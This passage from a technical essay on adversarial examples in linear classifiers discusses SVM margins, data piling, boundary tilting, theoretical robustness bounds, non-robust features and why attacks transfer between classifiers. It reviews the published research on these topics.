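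Statisticians had criticized the SVM's reliance on the nearest points before adversarial examples became a research topic. When there are many inputs and few training points, a large share of the points often lie at exactly the minimum distance from the boundary, as all 100 do in the example above. Statisticians call this data piling. *Another Look at DWD* (2015) gives an example with 200 inputs in which 65 of 100 points become support vectors. Carmichael and Marron say that piling can make the boundary sensitive to small-scale noise in the training data.

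One alternative is distance weighted discrimination, which *Multiway sparse distance weighted discrimination* (2021) describes as minimizing the sum of the inverse distances from all the points to the boundary. Points near the boundary have the most influence, but distant ones have some. In the 100-point example, the method puts 98 points at a distance of 8.62 and the two odd ones at 0.51, which is much closer to the compromise than to the SVM.

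Zhang and Zhou (2013), in *Large Margin Distribution Machine*, optimize the mean and variance of the margins. They cite theoretical results that the distribution of margins matters more than the minimum margin for accuracy on new data. Low variance is not good in itself, since the SVM in the example has zero variance. *On the Optimization of Margin Distribution* (2022) counts only deviations below the average, so it does not penalize points unusually far from the boundary. Both methods aim at ordinary accuracy, so any gain in robustness would be a side effect.

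In *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, Olfat and Aswani (2018) apply the idea to robustness. They subtract a multiple of the average score y·f(x) from the soft-margin SVM's objective, which leaves the problem as easy to solve as before. They also construct an example in which this improves both accuracy and robustness. Half of the positive inputs are at (10, 0), a quarter at (1, 2) and a quarter at (1, −2), and the negative inputs mirror them. The table shows the margins when the training set happens to contain no points at (1, −2) or its mirror image. Each point's mirror image has the same margin.

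| Input | Share of inputs | SVM | SVM with average-margin term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 25% | −1.34 | 0.63 |
| (1, 2) | 25% | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| (10, 0) | 50% | 4.47 | 9.84 |

The standard SVM has the larger minimum margin on its training set, 2.24 against 1.34, but it misclassifies the inputs outside that set. The modified SVM classifies everything correctly. It is more robust than the standard SVM to attacks smaller than 0.63 and to those between 4.47 and 9.84, but less robust to those between 1.34 and 2.24. The example depends on an unlucky training sample, and such samples become rare as the training set grows. Olfat and Aswani expect their method to work best with limited data.

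They also tested it on 0s and 1s from MNIST, using a tenth of the training data and averaging over 50 runs. Under perturbations of size 1, the modified SVM classified 98.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.1% for the standard SVM. But the standard SVM reached only 94.0% even when the perturbations were negligible, which is surprisingly low for such an easy task. A few runs in which a badly chosen C put every image in the larger class could explain this. An adversarially trained SVM is a fairer comparison, and it reached 97.9%, only 0.4 points below the modified SVM.

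## Boundaries tilted by overfitting

When an SVM accepts a smaller average margin to keep the closest training points farther from its boundary, the boundary rotates away from the one midway between the class means. Tanay and Griffin base their explanation of adversarial examples on this rotation. Realistic images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part and still run close alongside it, so a small step in an unusual direction crosses the boundary. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting and say it happens when the boundary leans along directions in which the data hardly vary. They attribute the most harmful cases to overfitting, in which a classifier adapts to peculiarities of its training set.

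### Mirror images and the deviation angle

Tanay and Griffin measure tilt by reflecting inputs through the boundary. The mirror image of x lies on the other side at the same distance, so its score has the same size and the opposite sign:

mirror image of x = x − 2·f(x)·w/‖w‖².

For the classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input (3, 4) has a score of 20, and its reflection across the decision boundary, (−1.8, −2.4), has a score of −20. Under a strict definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples if this reflection turns each class into the other. A set of half-black, half-white images meets this condition, because reflection only swaps black and white.

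Real classes rarely do, so they also define a measure of degree, the adversarial strength. Call the class means i and j, and let m be the mirror image of i. If m coincides with j, an attacker has to turn the average member of one class into the average member of the other. If m is close to i, a slight change is enough. The adversarial strength is

arctan((distance from m to j) / (distance from m to i)),

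which runs from zero to a right angle.

This quantity equals the deviation angle δ, the angle between w and the line joining the class means, when the boundary passes through the midpoint of the means. If the means are 2a apart, i lies a·cos δ from the boundary and m lies 2a·cos δ from i. By the law of cosines, m is 2a·sin δ from j. The ratio of m's distance from j to its distance from i is therefore tan δ, so the strength is δ. If the boundary doesn't pass through the midpoint, one class has stronger adversarial examples than the other.

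The nearest-centroid classifier has a deviation angle of zero. Tanay and Griffin simply assumed in 2016 that it minimizes the problem, even where it has adversarial examples of its own. A later essay supplies a reason, which is that this classifier has the largest average margin. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, express the average margin of two equally large classes, w·(difference between the means)/(2‖w‖), through the deviation angle:

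average margin = ½ · (distance between the class means) · cos δ.

In the 100-point example, the hard-margin SVM's deviation angle of 84.2° gives an average margin of 9.80 · cos 84.2° ≈ 0.995. The adversarial strength and the average margin therefore describe the same thing and share the same limitations. Neither depends on how the margins are distributed around their average, and both are Euclidean.

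### How far a boundary can tilt without changing its answers

A large tilt need not cost accuracy. Tanay and Griffin consider data with a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with variance V in one direction and a much smaller variance v in a perpendicular one. If the weight vector turns towards the low-variance direction, from angle θ₁ to θ₂, the share of inputs that change class is

(1/π)·[arctan(√(v/V)·tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v/V)·tan θ₁)].

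We can see why by stretching the low-variance direction until the cloud of data is round. No point crosses the boundary, but a tilt of θ becomes arctan(√(v/V)·tan θ). In a round cloud, the share of points between two lines through the centre is the angle between them divided by π.

With a variance ratio of one in a million, √(v/V) is 0.001. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle (9 to 81 degrees) then changes only 0.2% of the labels. The typical distance to the boundary is nearly proportional to cos θ, so it shrinks by a factor of 6.3. Continuing to 99% of a right angle brings the total to about 2% of the labels changed and the distance to 1/63 of its starting value.

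For a classifier to be accurate, each class mean usually has to lie more than about one standard deviation from the boundary, measured along w. The means can therefore be very close to the boundary only if the standard deviation in that direction is even smaller.

The formula proves that accurate, badly tilted boundaries exist, but it doesn't explain why a learning algorithm would produce one, especially a maximum-margin classifier, which would seem to avoid tilt by maximizing the margin. Tanay and Griffin answer that a few awkward training points may be impossible to classify correctly without tilting the boundary.

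### Angles measured in trained SVMs

They tested this on the half-black, half-white images, for which an SVM had found the nearest-centroid boundary. They replaced 5% of the 10,000 training images with pure noise but kept the labels. A classifier will get half of the noise images wrong on average, so the lowest achievable error rate is 2.5%.

A soft-margin SVM had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of 0.032 right angles. The hard-margin SVM had no training errors and a deviation angle of 0.97 right angles. The right half of each image has 5,000 pixels, which gave the hard-margin SVM enough freedom to find weights that fit the labels of all 500 noise images and still separate black from white.

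The identity converts these angles into distances. The class means differ by about 0.95 in each of the 5,000 pixels, so they are about 67 apart. The average margin is therefore about 33.5 for the soft-margin SVM and 1.6 for the hard-margin one. A change of length 1.6 spread over 10,000 pixels is about four grey levels out of 255 per pixel. Tanay and Griffin describe the resulting perturbation as barely perceptible and meaningless, like those that fool deep networks on photographs. The hard-margin SVM is this easy to fool even though no linear classifier has a larger minimum margin on this training set.

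Next they trained SVMs to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, with seven values of C between 10⁻⁵ and 10. The table gives the extremes of both experiments. The cosine is the average margin divided by the largest possible margin.

| SVM | Deviation angle, as a share of a right angle | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Half-images with noise, soft margin | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| Half-images with noise, hard margin | 0.97 | 0.047 |
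| MNIST, C = 10⁻⁵ | 0.048 | 0.997 |
| MNIST, C = 10 | 0.92 | 0.125 |

The two digit classes are nearly equal in size, and the distance between their means does not depend on C. The average margin therefore falls about eightfold, from 0.997 to 0.125 of its maximum.

Test error was lowest at C = 10⁻². For larger values, training error approached zero while test error rose. Tanay and Griffin report that the angle grew almost linearly with log C, which puts it at roughly 45° at C = 10⁻², with a cosine of about 0.7. On that estimate, the average margin shrank by slightly more than a quarter as C increased to 10⁻² and accuracy on new digits improved. It then shrank nearly sixfold as C increased further and accuracy fell.

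The directions of the tilt are also consistent with this explanation. Up to C = 10⁻², the weight vector moved away from the line between the means mostly along directions in which the digits vary a lot. At larger C, directions of low variance began to dominate, and the weights came to look like noise. The weight vector never moved along directions with no variance, since these cannot help fit the data.

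### Why the strength of regularization sets the angle

The 2018 essay explains the effect of C through the size of w. A point at signed distance d from the boundary, positive on the correct side, has a hinge loss of max(1 − ‖w‖·d, 0). If ‖w‖ is small enough, ‖w‖·d is below 1 for every training point, so each contributes 1 − ‖w‖·d, and minimizing the total means maximizing the average margin. If ‖w‖ is very large, misclassified points are almost the only ones that contribute, and the SVM minimizes how far they are on the wrong side.

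In the first case, Carmichael and Marron proved that a small enough C gives the nearest-centroid direction. Every training point strictly inside the strip enters w with the same coefficient, C, so once the strip contains all the points of two equally large classes, w is C times the difference between their sums. This is guaranteed when C is below 2/(nD²), where n is the number of points per class and D is the largest distance between points of opposite classes. For example, with 6,000 images per class and D = 15, the threshold is about 1.5 · 10⁻⁶, a little below the smallest value Tanay and Griffin used, at which a small angle remained.

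Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a weight penalty is a crude substitute for adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) argues the opposite for linear models. Adversarial training shifts the loss function, and a large enough shift puts all the data in the region the loss treats as misclassified. A weight penalty instead rescales the loss and remains stable at any strength. The two methods can complement each other when the perturbations are small.

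### Three types of adversarial example

Tanay and Griffin sort adversarial examples by whether the boundary's tilt lowers the error rate. Their reference point is the linear classifier with the lowest achievable error rate. If several tie, they take the one with the smallest deviation angle.

- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself, because the two classes are rarely mirror images of each other.
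- Type 1 affects classifiers that deviate from it by no more than the reference classifier does. Here the loss of robustness can be the price of better accuracy.
- Type 2 affects classifiers that deviate further. Some other linear classifier is at least as accurate and has weaker adversarial examples.

In the MNIST experiment, they assign C = 10⁻⁵ to type 0, the next three values to type 1, and the three largest to type 2. Only type 2 is a defect that better training could remove without reducing accuracy. Type 1 examples can also be very strong on some problems, so a large angle does not by itself prove overfitting.

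### Rescaled pixels

Regularization prevents this tilting only if it acts on the original pixels. Before training, many practitioners subtract each pixel's average and divide by its standard deviation. Tanay and Griffin did this for a soft-margin SVM trained on 3s and 7s, with C chosen for the best performance. Test error was 1.2%, slightly lower than without rescaling, but the deviation angle in the original pixel space was 0.95 of a right angle, larger than for any of the SVMs trained on raw pixels.

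The cause is a change in the penalty. Let sᵢ be the standard deviation of pixel i. A weight of uᵢ on the rescaled pixel has the same effect as a weight of wᵢ = uᵢ/sᵢ on the original, so the SVM's penalty becomes

½(s₁²w₁² + s₂²w₂² + …).

For a pixel with a standard deviation of 0.001, the penalty is a millionth of what it would otherwise be. The SVM can then put very large weights on pixels near the edge of the image that hardly vary, so an attacker can change the classification by altering those pixels without altering the digit.

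Whitening applies the same rescaling to combinations of pixels, so that the data vary equally in every direction. After whitening, the SVM had a test error of 1.5% and an angle of 1.00, to two decimals. Changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it because rounding errors had left slight variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified that variance. Tanay and Griffin note that ignoring directions whose variance is below some minimum would avoid this extreme case.

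Stronger regularization would not bring back the original nearest-centroid boundary. Carmichael and Marron's result implies that a small C leads to the nearest-centroid direction in the rescaled space. In the original pixels, each weight is then the difference between the pixel's class means, divided by its variance, which still favours pixels that hardly vary.

These experiments also expose a weakness in the three types. Tanay and Griffin call these adversarial examples strong type 2, but both classifiers were slightly more accurate than the best SVM on raw pixels. Showing that the examples are type 2 would require an equally accurate linear classifier with a smaller angle, which Tanay and Griffin do not present. The experiments do show that a boundary can tilt almost completely without any rise in test error.

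### Data piling and outliers

Tanay and Griffin trace their idea to Marron, Todd and Ahn, who in 2007 described data piling, the tendency of many training points to lie at exactly the same distance from an SVM's boundary.

When n training points have at least n − 1 features, there are generally directions along which all the points in each class project to a single point. The maximal data piling direction is the one that puts the two classes' points farthest apart. Carmichael and Marron prove that the hard-margin SVM always points in the maximal data piling direction of its support vectors.

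If every point piles up, the average margin equals the minimum margin. By the identity, cos δ is then the gap between the piles divided by the distance between the class means, so the boundary is strongly tilted when the gap is much smaller than that distance.

Piling can occur without a tilt away from the training means. *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) studies the SVM as the number of features grows while the number of training points stays fixed. With clean data, all points of a class end up with equal weight, so the SVM's weight vector points along the difference between the training means. The deviation angle is therefore zero, even though the data pile up completely.

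The training means are noisy. One of Nakayama's simulations has 20,000 features, ten ordinary points per class and true means 55 apart. According to the formulas, this noise puts the training means 84 apart. Training points would lie about 42 from the boundary of a clean SVM, but new points only about 18. The boundary would be tilted by 49 degrees relative to the one given by the true means.

Nakayama then adds outliers, which are training points displaced in directions unrelated to the difference between the classes. The SVM has to keep these on the correct side of the boundary too. If only one class has an outlier, the main effect can be a shift in the intercept that moves the boundary towards the other, clean class. In the simulation, the SVM misclassified 95% of new points from the clean class when the outlier was at an effective distance of 32 from the midpoint between the classes, but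 only 2% when it was at 42. Closer outliers do more harm because the SVM has less distance in which to separate them.

If each class has an outlier at the same distance, the two shifts cancel. The scores of new points approach those of the clean SVM, and there were no errors in the simulation even with outliers at an effective distance of only 14. But fitting the outliers requires a larger weight vector, which shrinks the margin by a factor of 4.2. Since the scores of new points stay about the same, their distances to the boundary shrink by the same factor, from about 18 to 4.3. The tilt relative to the true means rises from 49 to 81 degrees.

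| Training set | Errors on new points | Typical distance of new points from the boundary | Tilt from the true difference between the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | almost none | 18 | 49° |
| One close outlier in each class | none | 4.3 | 81° |

The distances and angles in this table are calculated from Nakayama's formulas, and the paper does not test attacks. Its theorems assume that the outliers' displacements are nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes and to one another. Under those assumptions, two outliers in the training data can make a classifier four times easier to fool without changing its accuracy.

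Nakayama suggests correcting the intercept or using a soft margin, which caps the influence of each point. Correcting the intercept could prevent the misclassifications, but only changing the direction of w can restore the average margin, because the identity does not involve the intercept.

### Does the average margin fall because of overfitting?

Wu and Yu conclude that overfitting cannot explain the decline in average margin. In their experiment on 0s and 1s, they trained the logistic regression for far longer than necessary. Neither training error nor test error ever rose, but the average margin kept falling on both sets. (Their main text says that test "accuracy" decreased, but the appendix makes clear that they mean error.)

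The parallel decline on the test set is weak evidence for this. By the identity, the average margin on any balanced set depends only on w and the two class means. Large training and test sets drawn from the same source have nearly the same means, so their average margins must fall together regardless of why the boundary tilts. They would also have fallen together for Tanay and Griffin's SVMs on 3s and 7s, which did overfit.

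The steady test error is better evidence, but it rules out only overfitting that damages accuracy. Nakayama's symmetric outliers reduce the margins of new points without causing errors. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) similarly concludes that fitting noisy labels may leave test accuracy intact but severely harm robustness. In experiments in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), mistakes by human labellers did less harm than uniformly random errors at the same rate.

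Wu and Yu have stronger support for their claim that bad labels are not required. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) compares two linear classifiers trained against attacks. One is the robust maximum-margin classifier, which fits every training point even after the worst perturbation, and the other is regularized by a penalty on its weights. The maximum-margin classifier is the best possible defence for the training points, but it has higher robust error on new data than the regularized classifier, even without label noise.

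*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) cautions that such results depend heavily on the data distribution and on linear models. They also leave open whether some other classifier that fits its training data perfectly could be robust.

In 2018, Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on every pair of digits and found that the strength of the tilt also depended on how hard the pair was to separate. They contrast 7s and 9s, a hard pair, with 0s and 1s, the easy pair that Wu and Yu used. The boundary doesn't have to tilt as much to fit 0s and 1s, so Wu and Yu were unlikely to see test error rise.

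Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as overfitting. Wu and Yu have shown that the average margin can fall without a rise in test error, which is one definition of overfitting. But their logistic regression clearly overfits if the term means letting a few unusual training points determine the boundary at the expense of the rest, since its final weights depend only on the points nearest the boundary. Wu and Yu found that stopping training early limited the fall in average margin, though they did not consider it sufficient.

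Both versions predict that a stronger weight penalty will raise a linear classifier's average margin. They differ on whether good test accuracy indicates that the penalty is strong enough. The rescaled digits and the symmetric outliers suggest that it doesn't.

### Regularization in deep networks

In 2016 Tanay and Griffin hypothesized that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also type 2, because they have the same noisy appearance, and that suitable regularization might remove them. They acknowledged that this might be impossible, since networks usually have more parameters than there are training images.

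Two years later they tested the idea on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using all ten MNIST digits. They trained one version with a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ and another with 10⁻¹. The stronger weight decay reduced test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the changes needed to fool the network were larger and made more sense to a human. As evidence of robustness, they showed one example per digit but did not report robust accuracy. They also reported that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear.

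Later results support that reservation. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that removing weight decay from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by 5.06 percentage points, but that tuning it more finely could add little. Weight decay is a useful supplement to adversarial training. Ordinary training still leaves networks vulnerable to attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

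Adversarial training has improved robustness much more. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions, which would explain why the perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks look more like real images. The gradient penalty that made an ImageNet classifier nearly as robust as adversarial training did also fits Tanay and Griffin's view, because it limits sensitivity to the pixels. The prediction that stronger weight regularization would eliminate adversarial examples in deep networks has failed, but the broader idea of regularizing in pixel space has had some success.

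A single angle is too simple a description of a network. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly classified test images and searched for the nearest boundary point of each. They then repeated the search up to 50 times, each time in directions perpendicular to all those already found. In an ordinarily trained network, the changes needed to reach the boundary became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction. In a linear classifier with two classes, the search would find only one direction, since moving perpendicular to w never changes the score.

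The training method affected these distances far more than the architecture or test accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter.

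## Limits that the data set for every linear classifier

Tanay and Griffin treat the worst tilting as a fault that better training could correct, but even a boundary with no tilt runs close to the data if the two classes are close together on average. Some researchers therefore attribute adversarial examples to the task itself and to the features that separate the classes, which would mean that no choice of margin can remove the problem.

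### A bound from the class means

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measure robustness by the average Euclidean distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove an upper bound on it that holds for every linear classifier, regardless of the training method. For two equally common classes and a boundary through the origin, it is

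average distance ≤ ½·(distance between the class means) + 2·M·R,

where R is the error rate and M is the length of the longest input. With an intercept, the second term doubles.

The first term comes from the cosine identity in the previous section, by which the average margin is at most half the distance between the class means. The second term corrects for errors. A misclassified input at distance m contributes −m to the average margin, but Fawzi and colleagues count it as m, which adds 2m. A boundary through the origin is at most M from every input, and the classifier misclassifies a share R of them, so the corrections add at most 2MR to the average.

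Fawzi and colleagues trained soft-margin SVMs on two tasks, with every image scaled to length 1.

| | 4s against 5s (MNIST) | Aeroplanes against cars (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance between the class means | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Average distance to the linear SVM's boundary | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Average distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Training error of the linear SVM | 4.8% | 14.5% |

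The full bound is loose here. With M = 1, the error term alone is at least 0.10 for the digits and 0.29 for the photographs, where it is several times the measured distance. The first term is more informative because it limits the average margin whatever the error rate.

A rough comparison separates the effect of the boundary's flatness on vulnerability from the effect of its tilt. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would have an average margin of at least 0.36 on the training digits, half their average distance to the nearest digit of the other class. No flat boundary can have an average margin above 0.14, and the SVM's was at most 0.08. The restriction to flat boundaries therefore reduces the average margin by a factor of about 2.6, and the tilt reduces it by a further factor of 1.75 or more. For the photographs, the factors are about 3.3 and 1.5.

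### What a curved boundary can use

The bound depends on the class means because a linear classifier's average score on each class depends only on that class's mean. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with square images that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They add a small amount a to every pixel in the first class and subtract it from every pixel in the second. Averaged over all positions of the line, the classes differ only by this slight shift in brightness. A linear classifier can still be perfectly accurate by adding up the pixels, but with d pixels its boundary is only a·√d from each image. This distance equals the bound for a classifier without errors, so no perfectly accurate linear classifier does better.

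For images of 2 × 2 pixels, they give a quadratic classifier that detects the direction of the line. If x₁ and x₂ are the left column and x₃ and x₄ the right one, its score can be written as

(x₁ − x₄)·(x₂ − x₃).

This is 1 for every vertical line and −1 for every horizontal one. Brightening all the pixels equally changes neither difference, so the attacker has to alter the line itself. The distance to the boundary is 0.71, compared with 0.1 for the linear classifier when a = 0.05.

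Quadratic classifiers can use the average products of pairs of pixels, which may differ between classes whose means are nearly the same. Fawzi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the robustness of these classifiers, which is usually larger than the linear one. A larger upper bound allows more robustness but doesn't guarantee it. In their experiments on the digits, the average distance rose from 0.08 for the linear SVM to 0.19 with a quadratic kernel, 0.24 with a cubic one and 0.32 with a narrow RBF kernel. On the photographs, it stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 for every SVM, although the kernels reduced test error from 21.3% to between 13% and 16%.

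The distances for the kernel SVMs come from a search that can miss the nearest adversarial example. Han and Rubinstein found that gradient searches often fail against narrow RBF kernels, so the 0.32 may be too high. Fawzi and colleagues attribute vulnerability to classifiers being too inflexible for their task. The line images show that inflexibility can cause vulnerability, but the photographs show that extra flexibility can improve accuracy without improving robustness.

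### Why random noise does so little

Fawzi and colleagues also compare the shortest harmful perturbation with random noise. Only a perturbation's component along w moves an input towards a flat boundary. The shortest harmful perturbation points entirely along w, but random noise is spread over all d dimensions, so its component along w is typically about 1/√d of its length. Noise must therefore be longer by a factor of order √d to reach the boundary, and they prove upper and lower bounds of this form.

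The experiments measured the longest random noise that changed the SVM's answer at most 1% of the time. The noise's component along w is close to normally distributed, and a normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The noise should therefore be √d/2.33 times as long as the shortest successful attack, or 12 times for a digit with 784 pixels and 24 times for a photograph with 3,072 values. The measured ratios were 0.97/0.08 ≈ 12 for digits and 0.94/0.04 ≈ 24 for photographs. On digits, a linear SVM can thus withstand random noise almost as large as the image itself and still fail under an attack of length 0.08.

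### Ten thousand weak inputs

Because of the same square root, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and almost completely vulnerable. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 independent numbers, each normally distributed with a mean of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each number's sign matches the label only 51.6% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean is therefore four standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.997% of the time.

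An attacker now moves every number by 0.08 against the label. The change is small compared with each number's standard deviation of 1, but it moves the average by eight of the average's standard deviations, and accuracy falls to 0.003%. If the signs of the changes were random, the average would typically move by only 0.0008, and accuracy would barely change.

Neither tilt nor overfitting plays any part in this. The classifier that averages the inputs is the nearest-centroid classifier, and it is also the most accurate classifier possible for these data. Changing the classifier cannot help either, because the attack gives each class exactly the distribution that the other class had before. Any classifier's accuracy under this attack therefore equals its original error rate. (Whether such an attack also changes the true class is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

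In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) add one strong input, which equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and the opposite label otherwise. An attacker limited to changes of 0.08 cannot reverse this input's sign, because that takes a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong input is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

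To do better, a classifier must side with the weak inputs when they contradict the strong one. But an attack on the weak inputs creates exactly this contradiction in the 95% of cases where the strong input is right, and the classifier then sides with the wrong answer. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ·p/(1 − p).

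For p = 95%, the bound is 19δ, so a 99% accurate classifier has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not, and more data does not weaken it.

A second theorem covers standard training of a soft-margin SVM. If the weak inputs have a mean of at least 4/√d (0.04 for 10,000 weak inputs) and p is at most 97.5%, the SVM is more than 99% accurate without an attack but less than 1% accurate under attack. An SVM trained against the attack relies on the strong input alone, and its accuracy is p with or without the attack. The proof first shows by symmetry that the ordinary SVM gives all the weak inputs equal weight. It then shows that their combined weight must be at least as large as the strong input's, since otherwise the cases where the strong input is wrong would add too much hinge loss.

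The theorem assumes that the SVM minimizes its average loss over the whole distribution rather than over a finite training set, and that the regularization gives w a length of 1. It does not cover the hard-margin SVM, which does not exist for this distribution because the classes overlap. Tsipras and colleagues say that they chose the soft-margin SVM for mathematical convenience and that the proof also works for logistic regression.

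As in the earlier example with one strong input and many weak ones, a Euclidean margin favours the weak inputs, because the class means are 8 apart on them but only 1.8 apart on the strong one (for p = 95%). A margin in the attacker's norm would favour the strong input, which would make the classifier robust but reduce its accuracy to 95%. The first theorem rules out gaining this robustness without losing accuracy.

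To see whether real data behave similarly, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers with logistic loss to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only slightly related to the class. Adversarial training, against changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, left weight only on pixels with a stronger relation and raised robust test accuracy from 15% to 75%. Its effect on ordinary accuracy is unclear. Their table gives the adversarially trained classifier only 70% on unaltered test digits, but robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so the two figures can't both be right. They also found that ordinary training on a few strongly related pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training. They note that some of the weak relations in a small training set may be accidents of sampling, which connects this account to overfitting.

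### Are the weak features real?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) claims that image data sets contain features of this kind and that neural networks rely on them. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if the worst permitted perturbation can remove or reverse that correlation.

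For a linear feature a·x, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, reduces the definition to a formula:

correlation under attack = correlation − ε·(dual norm of a)/(standard deviation of a·x).

In the example above, setting ε = 0.08 changes the correlation between the label and the average of the weak inputs from 0.97 to −0.97. The strong input's correlation with the label falls only from 0.90 to 0.82.

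Ilyas and colleagues tested their claim by training networks on images with apparently wrong labels. For each training image in CIFAR-10, they chose another class, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

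With target classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, the target depended on the original class, so all dog images might be labeled as cats. The visible content of the training images was then consistently paired with the wrong label, but the network still classified 43.7% of ordinary images correctly. The small perturbations must therefore have contained information that helps to classify ordinary images.

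The first version, the random one, is weaker evidence than the second because an attack can also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, as Goh notes in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019). He trained a linear model on each version's relabelled images using only robust features. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% for the first version and 6.8% for the second. The latter is below chance, so robust features cannot explain the 43.7%.

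Nakkiran (2019) shows in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that other adversarial examples contain no such information. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. They fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but produced the intended wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the resulting network classified 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack.

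He also built a task with no weak features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, where black and white differ by 2, but a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed on almost all test images after changes of 0.01. Tanay and Griffin got a similar result with their half-black, half-white images. When they replaced 5% of the training set with pure noise, a hard-margin SVM fitted the noise and became easy to fool, although a robust linear classifier existed.

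Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), that overfitting can cause adversarial examples too. They claim only that useful non-robust features exist, so correcting faults like overfitting would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. This is compatible with Tanay and Griffin's view that some adversarial examples are unavoidable in an accurate classifier and others are defects.

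A calculation by Ilyas and colleagues brings the two accounts even closer. If each class is normally distributed with the same covariance Σ and the means are μ and −μ, the most accurate classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, which give more weight to directions in which the data vary little. Suppose one input has a mean equal to the label and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.05. The nearest-centroid classifier is 84% accurate with an average margin of 1.0. The most accurate classifier reaches 98.7%, but its weights are in the ratio 1 to 40, its average margin is 0.12, and its deviation angle is 83 degrees, even without overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues prove that training against Euclidean attacks effectively adds variance in every direction, which reduces the relative weight on the low-variance input.

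Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later objected, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, to calling non-robust features real. They made training images that contained only the non-robust features of an ordinary network. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, training with labels on these images retained 64.5% of the accuracy that the original images gave. Diffusion models, which learn without labels by removing noise from images, retained 14.1%. Contrastive learning, which learns to match altered versions of the same image, retained 7.4%. Images containing only robust features retained 77% to 88% with these three methods.

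Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. That is a good reason not to regard them as part of what an image depicts, but they still predict labels just as well, and an SVM is trained to predict labels.

### Why attacks transfer between linear classifiers

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one classifier also fools another. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features that both classifiers have learned. For linear classifiers, *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) gives a simpler reason that involves only the training points.

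Let w* be the weight vector of the hard-margin SVM on some training set. It is a combination of the training points,

w* = α₁y₁x₁ + α₂y₂x₂ + …,

where no α is negative and the sum of all the αᵢyᵢ is zero. Now take any other linear classifier, with weights w and intercept b, that separates the same points. Then

w·w* = sum of αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = sum of αᵢ·yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b).

Adding b to each w·xᵢ does not change the sum w·w* = Σαᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ), because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero. Each yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive because the second classifier classifies every training point correctly. Some of the αᵢ are positive and the rest are zero, so w·w* > 0. Moving a positive input along −w*, or a negative input along w*, therefore lowers the score for its true class under every linear classifier that separates the data, and a long enough move makes each of them misclassify it.

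The proof also shows that if the second classifier has minimum margin g and the SVM has minimum margin G, the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors is at least g/G. To fool the second classifier, a move along the SVM's direction therefore needs to be at most G/g times as long as the shortest attack on that classifier. If g is half of G, the move needs to be at most twice as long.

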